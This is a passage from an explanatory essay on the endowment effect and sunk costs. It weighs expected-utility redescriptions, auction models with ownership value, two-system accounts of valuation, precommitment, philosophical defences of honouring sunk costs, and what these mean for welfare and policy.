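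The mother can sensibly refuse, because Benjamin has had his chance. On Machina's view, a risk that someone has borne is used up but can still be relevant. The economist Peter Hammond showed in the 1980s that anyone who considers only future consequences and always carries out her plans must satisfy independence. So someone who violates independence must either consider more than future consequences or sometimes abandon her plans. The mother takes the past into account, which lets her keep to her plan.

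This answers the claim that any concern with the past is irrational, but it does little to justify using an unwanted opera ticket. The mother cares about a chance that Benjamin had and lost. A ticket's price is not a chance, and someone could care about fair chances without caring what she paid.

### Putting history into the outcome

A defender of expected utility can also redescribe the outcomes. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat", and once the mother gives them different utilities, she satisfies the theory again.

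The same approach works for sunk costs. In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen imagines that you have paid $120 to see a band. Someone then gives you a free ticket to see a band you like more, playing the same night, and nobody wants your first ticket. Suppose that the first concert is worth 8 to you, the second is worth 10, and wasting a ticket you paid for is worth −3.

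| How you got the first ticket | See the first band | See the band you like more |
|---|---|---|
| Bought it | 8 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Found it | 8 | 10 |

You see the first band only if you paid, and you maximise utility whether or not you paid. For the mug, we can subtract $4 for "giving up a mug that I own". An owner who would otherwise value the mug at $3 then asks for $7, which roughly matches the experiments with choosers.

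But the theory now rules out much less. Suppose an experimenter sells you the first ticket at ten different prices and records which band you would see at each. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of choice. If the price is sunk and too small to affect your wealth, the standard theory allows only two of them (ignoring ties), since you must pick the same band every time. If we can attach any penalty to any price, the theory allows all 1,024, so no result could count against it.

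Expected-utility theory can still make some testable predictions if we restrict the penalty for waste. If wasting a more expensive ticket is always worse, you can switch to the first band at most once as the price rises, which leaves 11 possible patterns of choice. A penalty for waste also implies that you would happily see the better band if a stranger could use your ticket. The instinctual valuation hypothesis could supply such restrictions by specifying which cues add value and when. The predictions would then depend on the hypothesis, with expected-utility theory supplying only the arithmetic.

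Redescription doesn't settle whether the preference is sensible either. Kauppinen borrows the philosopher John Broome's principle that it is rational to prefer one alternative to another only if they differ in some good or bad respect. The $120 is gone whichever band you see, so Kauppinen thinks that using the ticket does you no good and that the preference is coherent but irrational. That verdict requires a view about what is good for people, which the mathematics doesn't contain.

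### Markets with attached owners

Economic theory would be in more trouble if attachment to possessions made markets impossible to analyse. Computer scientists who study auctions have found that much of the analysis survives. Babaioff, Dobzinski and Oren (2018), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Endowment Effect*, add an ownership term to the value that each buyer puts on a set of goods:

value of *T* to an owner of *S* = *v*(*T*) + (α − 1) × *v*(the part of *T* that is also in *S*)

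Here *v* is the buyer's ordinary valuation and α (alpha) measures the strength of the endowment effect. If α is 1, there is no effect. If it is 2, owning a good doubles its value, which is about what the mug experiments suggest.

They then look for a Walrasian equilibrium, in which each good has a price, every buyer has the set of goods that suits her best at those prices, and any unsold good is free. Such an equilibrium often does not exist. Suppose two concert seats are for sale. Ann will go only with a friend, so the pair is worth $30 to her and a single seat is worth nothing. Bob wants one seat and values it at $20.

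- If Ann gets both seats, each must cost at least $20, or Bob would buy one. But then the pair costs $40, which is more than Ann will pay.
- If Bob gets a seat, the other goes unsold and is free. His own seat must then be free too, or he would prefer the other one. But if both are free, Ann wants the pair.

No prices satisfy both Ann and Bob. But if α is 1.5, Ann values the pair at $45 once she owns it. At $20 a seat, she is then content to keep both, and Bob is content to go without.

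Babaioff and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists when α equals 2 and valuations are submodular, meaning that a good adds less value the more goods a buyer already has. Ann's valuation is not submodular, because the second seat is worth more to her than the first. Ezra, Feldman and Friedler (2019), in *A General Framework for Endowment Effects in Combinatorial Markets*, replace the multiplier with a more general added term and extend the result to a wider class of valuations.

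The main loss is efficiency. In the standard theory, goods in a Walrasian equilibrium go to the people who value them most. With an endowment effect, they can stay with an owner whose ordinary value for them is lower than someone else's. If a painting is ordinarily worth $30 to its owner and $50 to a collector, doubling the owner's value to $60 prevents a sale. But the loss is limited, because when α is 2, the painting can stay with its owner only if its ordinary value to the owner is at least half its value to the collector. The same limit holds for whole markets in both papers, where an equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible total value.

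These theorems show that an added ownership value is compatible with prices, equilibrium and useful limits on inefficiency. They are about imaginary buyers, so they don't show that real markets lose less than half. They also measure efficiency by the ordinary valuations, as if the extra value did the owner no good.

### One scale of value or several

Redish and colleagues go further and doubt that each person has a single scale for comparing everything, which an ownership term would still require. They point out that people can rank the same goods differently depending on whether they are asked what they would pay, what they would sell for or which they would choose.

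In a well-known example, people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a large one, yet put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $4. If those prices are right, she finds the long shot as good as $6 and the safer bet only as good as $4, so she should prefer the long shot. Yet she chooses the safer bet. No single ranking fits all of these answers, though mistakes in naming prices, like those in the mug experiments, could produce the same contradiction.

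The animal evidence comes from rats that work harder for cocaine than for saccharin but pick saccharin when given the choice. Redish and colleagues explain this by a conflict between habit and deliberation. In the effort tests, each reward requires more lever presses than the last.

A single scale can also produce this pattern. Suppose a rat's first drink of saccharin is worth 5 and its second only 1, while every dose of cocaine is worth 4.5. The first reward requires 1 unit of effort, the next 2, and so on. The rat works for one drink of saccharin and then stops, but it works for four doses of cocaine, a total of 10 units of effort. It still chooses saccharin if it is offered one or the other at the start. To rule this out, an experimenter has to show that the rankings still differ when the rats have recently had the same amounts of both rewards. Cocaine also changes the rat's state, so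 its wants may differ before and after a dose.

The weak correlation between people's buying and selling prices for lotteries is better evidence against a single scale, because diminishing returns can't easily explain it. But it doesn't show that two brain systems are responsible, since people may have different habits for buying and selling.

### Does precommitment need two valuations?

Precommitment means removing an option in advance because you expect to choose badly when you face it. Redish and colleagues give the example of someone who skips a party because she knows she will drink if she goes. They argue that precommitment "requires multiple valuation functions", citing a 2010 paper by Kurth-Nelson and Redish.

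If a person will rank her options later as she does now, she will later pick the one she now thinks best, so removing options can't help her and might hurt her. Someone who pays to remove an option must therefore either expect her ranking to change or dislike having the option for some other reason.

A changing ranking doesn't require two valuation functions, though. Suppose a woman always gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything later. The company at the party this evening is worth 2 to her and drinking is worth 6, but tomorrow's hangover is worth −10.

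| | At noon | At the party |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | No longer possible |
| Go and stay sober | ½ × 2 = 1 | 2 |
| Go and drink | ½ × (2 + 6 − 10) = −1 | 2 + 6 − ½ × 10 = 3 |

At noon she would most like to go and stay sober, but she foresees that she would drink if she went, so she stays home. The same formula produces both her noon ranking and her different evening ranking, so precommitment is evidence that rankings change over time, but not evidence against a single formula for value.

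Precommitment can occur even without a change in ranking. In 2001, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a theory in which resisting temptation itself lowers utility. If the effort of staying sober at the party lowers the woman's utility by 3, going is worth −1 overall, so she stays home even though she would not have drunk. This is another way of redescribing the outcome, because her utility depends on which options are available as well as on what she picks.

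An experimenter could test the two-system account against the single formula by keeping the timing fixed and varying the cues. If people decide at noon whether to drink at eight, the formula predicts the same answer whether or not a drink is in front of them. If an instinctual system responds to the sight and smell of drink, they should say yes more often when a drink is there.

Redish and colleagues also interpret it as precommitment when mice learn to refuse long delays in the offer zone, before they start waiting. Sweis, Thomas and Redish (2018), in *Mice learn to avoid regret*, followed 31 mice for 70 days. When delays of up to 30 seconds began on day 18, the mice accepted most offers whatever the delay, then quit many of them, and they earned less food. By about day 32, they had restored their food intake by running more laps and quitting sooner. They learned to refuse bad offers in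 the offer zone only later, and this did not increase how much food they earned.

The last finding suggests that the mice were doing more than maximising food. But a mouse with a single scale of value would also have reason to refuse an offer it would otherwise accept and then abandon, because refusing saves the trouble of waiting. The refusal is strictly precommitment only if the mouse expects to make the wrong decision once it is in the wait zone, and these mice usually corrected their mistakes there by quitting.

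### Do brain data matter to economics?

Gul and Pesendorfer raised a more general objection in *The case for mindless economics* (2008). They argue that economic models describe choices, not the brain. On their view, utility summarises what someone chooses, so a discovery about the nucleus accumbens can't refute it. They also argue that standard economics can describe mistakes and inconsistent preferences in its own terms.

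Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, answers that the first argument only defines economics in a way that excludes other evidence. He thinks the second stretches the meaning of ordinary words. Gul and Pesendorfer discuss American visitors to London who look the wrong way before crossing the road, and suggest that the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming may be unavailable to them. But the visitors can turn their heads. Psychologists would call looking the wrong way a practised response that takes effort to override. On that description, we would expect visitors to make fewer mistakes with practice and more while on the phone. Neither prediction follows from calling the right strategy "unavailable".

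Camerer also describes a case in which brain data predicted choices. He and his colleagues measured how strongly people avoided bets with unknown odds, and found that this was related to activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. They extended the relationship to a brain with no activity there and predicted a value of 0.85 for their measure. Patients with damage to the area later made choices that implied a value of 0.82. The match may be this close partly by luck, but nobody had thought of testing such patients before the scans.

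Another of his examples concerns the endowment effect. In a 2004 experiment, Lerner, Small and Loewenstein showed people four-minute film clips before asking them to price a set of highlighter pens. A disgusting clip eliminated the usual gap between buying and selling prices, and a sad one reversed it. This challenges the idea of stable preferences, but the evidence consists of prices, so Gul and Pesendorfer could accept it without any brain data.

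Their narrower point therefore seems right. A scan can't show that a theory of choice is false unless people's choices also differ from its predictions. But research on mechanisms can still be useful to economists. The instinctual hypothesis predicts that a barrier in front of a mug will lower its owner's price, and an economist can test that prediction whatever its origin. Physical measurements could also help with existing disputes. Camerer suggests detecting confusion from response times, pupil size and eye movements. Researchers could use these measures to check whether the people who misunderstand the pricing procedure are the ones who show a gap for mugs.

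### Can it be rational to honour a sunk cost?

Several philosophers reject the standard view that a past cost in itself gives you no reason to do anything. Kelly argues in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that later actions can sometimes redeem earlier ones. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his example of someone who wants other people's sacrifices for a valuable cause not to have been in vain. Her actions can still affect whether those sacrifices achieved anything. According to Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004), Kelly is more concerned to show that some actions people describe as honouring sunk costs may be rational than to defend honouring sunk costs as such.

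By Kauppinen's test, a past investment is truly sunk only if nothing you can do will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. The concert ticket is sunk by this test. But suppose Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction, has two equally good job offers. One is to help immigrants, and the other is to help young people, many of whom have problems with drugs or alcohol. If he takes the second job, his worst years will have taught him something useful. Kauppinen thinks this is a reason to take it, even if Jerry would be equally happy in either job and never thought about his past again. Later events can change the significance of earlier ones. For example, nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that depended on how long the fighting would last.

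Jerry's case is persuasive partly because the jobs are otherwise equal. The argument doesn't establish how much worse a job he should accept for the sake of his past, which is what matters in most hard cases. In a war, the wish to redeem sacrifices can also grow with each failed attempt, because the attempt adds more deaths to redeem. Someone who accepts Kelly's reason therefore needs to weigh it against the chance of success and the harm of failing again.

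Doody offers a different defence, based on people's wish to tell a flattering story about their choices. A person suffers what he calls "diachronic misfortune" if her sequence of choices leaves her worse off than another sequence would have done. Going to the opera hides the misfortune, because an observer can suppose that she wanted to go all along. His theory explains why only some past costs motivate people. Suppose a clerk short-changes you by mistakenly handing you an opera ticket in place of a $100 bill. You have lost $100, but you feel no pressure to go, because you never chose to buy the ticket. The theory also explains why people don't burn down their houses to get some use out of their fire insurance.

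The theory could also explain the opposite pattern. In a 1995 study, Chip Heath found that people sometimes abandon a project once its total cost exceeds its value, even if finishing would lose less money. Suppose someone buys a house for $200,000, planning to spend $50,000 on renovation, and the market then falls. She can sell the house for $170,000 as it is or $230,000 once renovated. Stopping would lose $30,000 and finishing would lose $20,000, but she may stop because spending $250,000 in total now looks like a mistake. Doody suggests that stopping can make the misfortune less obvious. An instinct that adds value to whatever a person has invested in would instead push her towards finishing.

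Doody argues that people have come to want a flattering story about themselves for its own sake, because those who looked reliable found better partners. He compares this desire to the taste for sweetness, which evolved because sugar provides energy, though it isn't unreasonable to enjoy a calorie-free sweetener. The comparison helps answer the objection that the desire is foolish when nobody is watching. But finishing a bad project can do far more harm than using a sweetener. The benefit of finishing also depends on the audience, since a manager whose colleagues all know about sunk costs may look more competent if she stops.

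Neither defence covers the cleanest experiments very well. Keeping the worse lottery doesn't redeem the work of counting letters or make a good story. Where the defences do apply, they identify something in the outcome that a person may reasonably care about. She can then finish the project while maximising expected utility, so these philosophers are disputing the textbook advice about sunk costs, not the expected-utility formula.

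### Is the added value good for the person?

If instinct does add value to a mug, an economist still has to decide whether to count it when asking what would make the owner better off. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, separates what a brain measurement records, what a model of choice infers from it and what is good for the person. The paper describes one model in which people act on a mixture of two utilities:

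utility acted on = λ × long-run utility + (1 − λ) × short-run utility

Here λ (lambda) is the weight on long-run interests, and a tempting cue may reduce it. Suppose an owner asks $7 for her mug. The lasting benefit to her might be $7, with λ equal to 1, or it might be $3, with a momentary pull of $11 and λ equal to one half. Her price is the same in both cases. Brain data could in principle help distinguish them, but as Zhu argues, no data can show that long-run utility is the one that ought to count.

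Zhu sets four conditions for using neural evidence in welfare judgements. The measurement must track the quantity in the model, the data must distinguish the model from competing ones, the researcher must state and defend a standard of welfare, and any policy use must be fair and feasible. The instinctual hypothesis doesn't yet meet the first two, because activity in the accumbens shell is not a clean measure of added instinctual value and existing experiments don't distinguish that value from loss aversion.

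Without brain data, one can still ask what the added value does for the person.

- **It might be lasting enjoyment.** An owner who grows fond of her mug and likes using it more is better off for having it, and the extra value should count.
- **It might be the pain of parting.** This is a real cost, but if she forgets the mug within a day, it is a small one.
- **It might be a pull without any enjoyment.** The pigeons that pecked a lit key and lost their food gained nothing that we know of. If a mug affects its owner in this way, the extra value is an error.

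Experimenters could distinguish these cases by taking mugs back from randomly chosen owners and tracking how they and the remaining owners feel over several weeks. If those who lost their mugs soon feel no worse than those who kept them, the high selling prices did not reflect a lasting benefit.

Even lasting enjoyment from ownership would not always justify leaving a good with its current owner. Suppose a painting is worth $30 to its owner and $50 to a collector, before counting the $30 that ownership adds for anyone. The owner wants $60, but the collector does not foresee his own attachment and offers at most $50, so there is no sale. Yet the painting would be worth $80 to the collector once he owned it. The sale is still worthwhile if the added value is counted for both of them, and only the owner's pain of parting counts against it.

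An evolutionary origin doesn't settle whether a tendency is a value or a bias, because love evolved too. The forum essay *Terminal Bias* suggests treating the difference as one of degree, depending on how much the tendency interferes with other things the person cares about. By that standard, staying for years in a failing career is more clearly a bias than refusing to sell a mug, which is almost harmless.

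### What follows for policy

The choice between buying and selling prices matters when a government decides how much a damaged habitat is worth. The hunters in the 1974 survey wanted about four times as much to accept the loss of a habitat as they would pay to save it. They were not holding the habitat, and a lack of substitutes may explain much of the gap, so the instinctual hypothesis gives officials no reason to dismiss the higher figure as instinct and prefer the lower one. If the hunters have a right to the habitat, the selling price is more relevant, though their survey answers may not measure it reliably.

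For sunk costs, the best policies don't depend on which explanation is correct. A company can decide before a project starts what results would make it stop, and have someone other than the project's founder judge whether it has reached that point. This should help whether the founder is justifying herself, avoiding a loss or following an instinct. It would do harm only where persistence is useful, for example because the founder knows something that the reviewer doesn't. Doody mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that people who expect to honour sunk costs can use this to overcome temptation, for example by buying an expensive gym membership. The random-price experiments suggest that the price alone would have little effect.

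In contingency management, a treatment for addiction, patients receive a small reward, often money, for each period without drugs. The treatment works better than one would expect if the reward merely made drugs more expensive. Redish and colleagues propose that it engages deliberation by making patients compare two outcomes, and they cite evidence that concrete rewards and training in imagining the future both improve results. This fits their account, but someone who gives extra weight to the present would also respond well to a prompt, tangible reward.

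Evidence that people make mistakes does not by itself justify regulation. Camerer notes that if people can easily buy advice or restraint, they may need less regulation. Free trials are a possible exception, since the seller profits from the customer's attachment. If holding a product raises what people will pay for it, a right to return it within two weeks may protect them less than it seems to, because they will decide while they have the product. A regulator could test this by randomly assigning customers to two groups. One group would return the product unless they asked to keep it, and the other would keep it unless they sent it back. Some months later, the regulator would ask both groups whether they were glad to have it.
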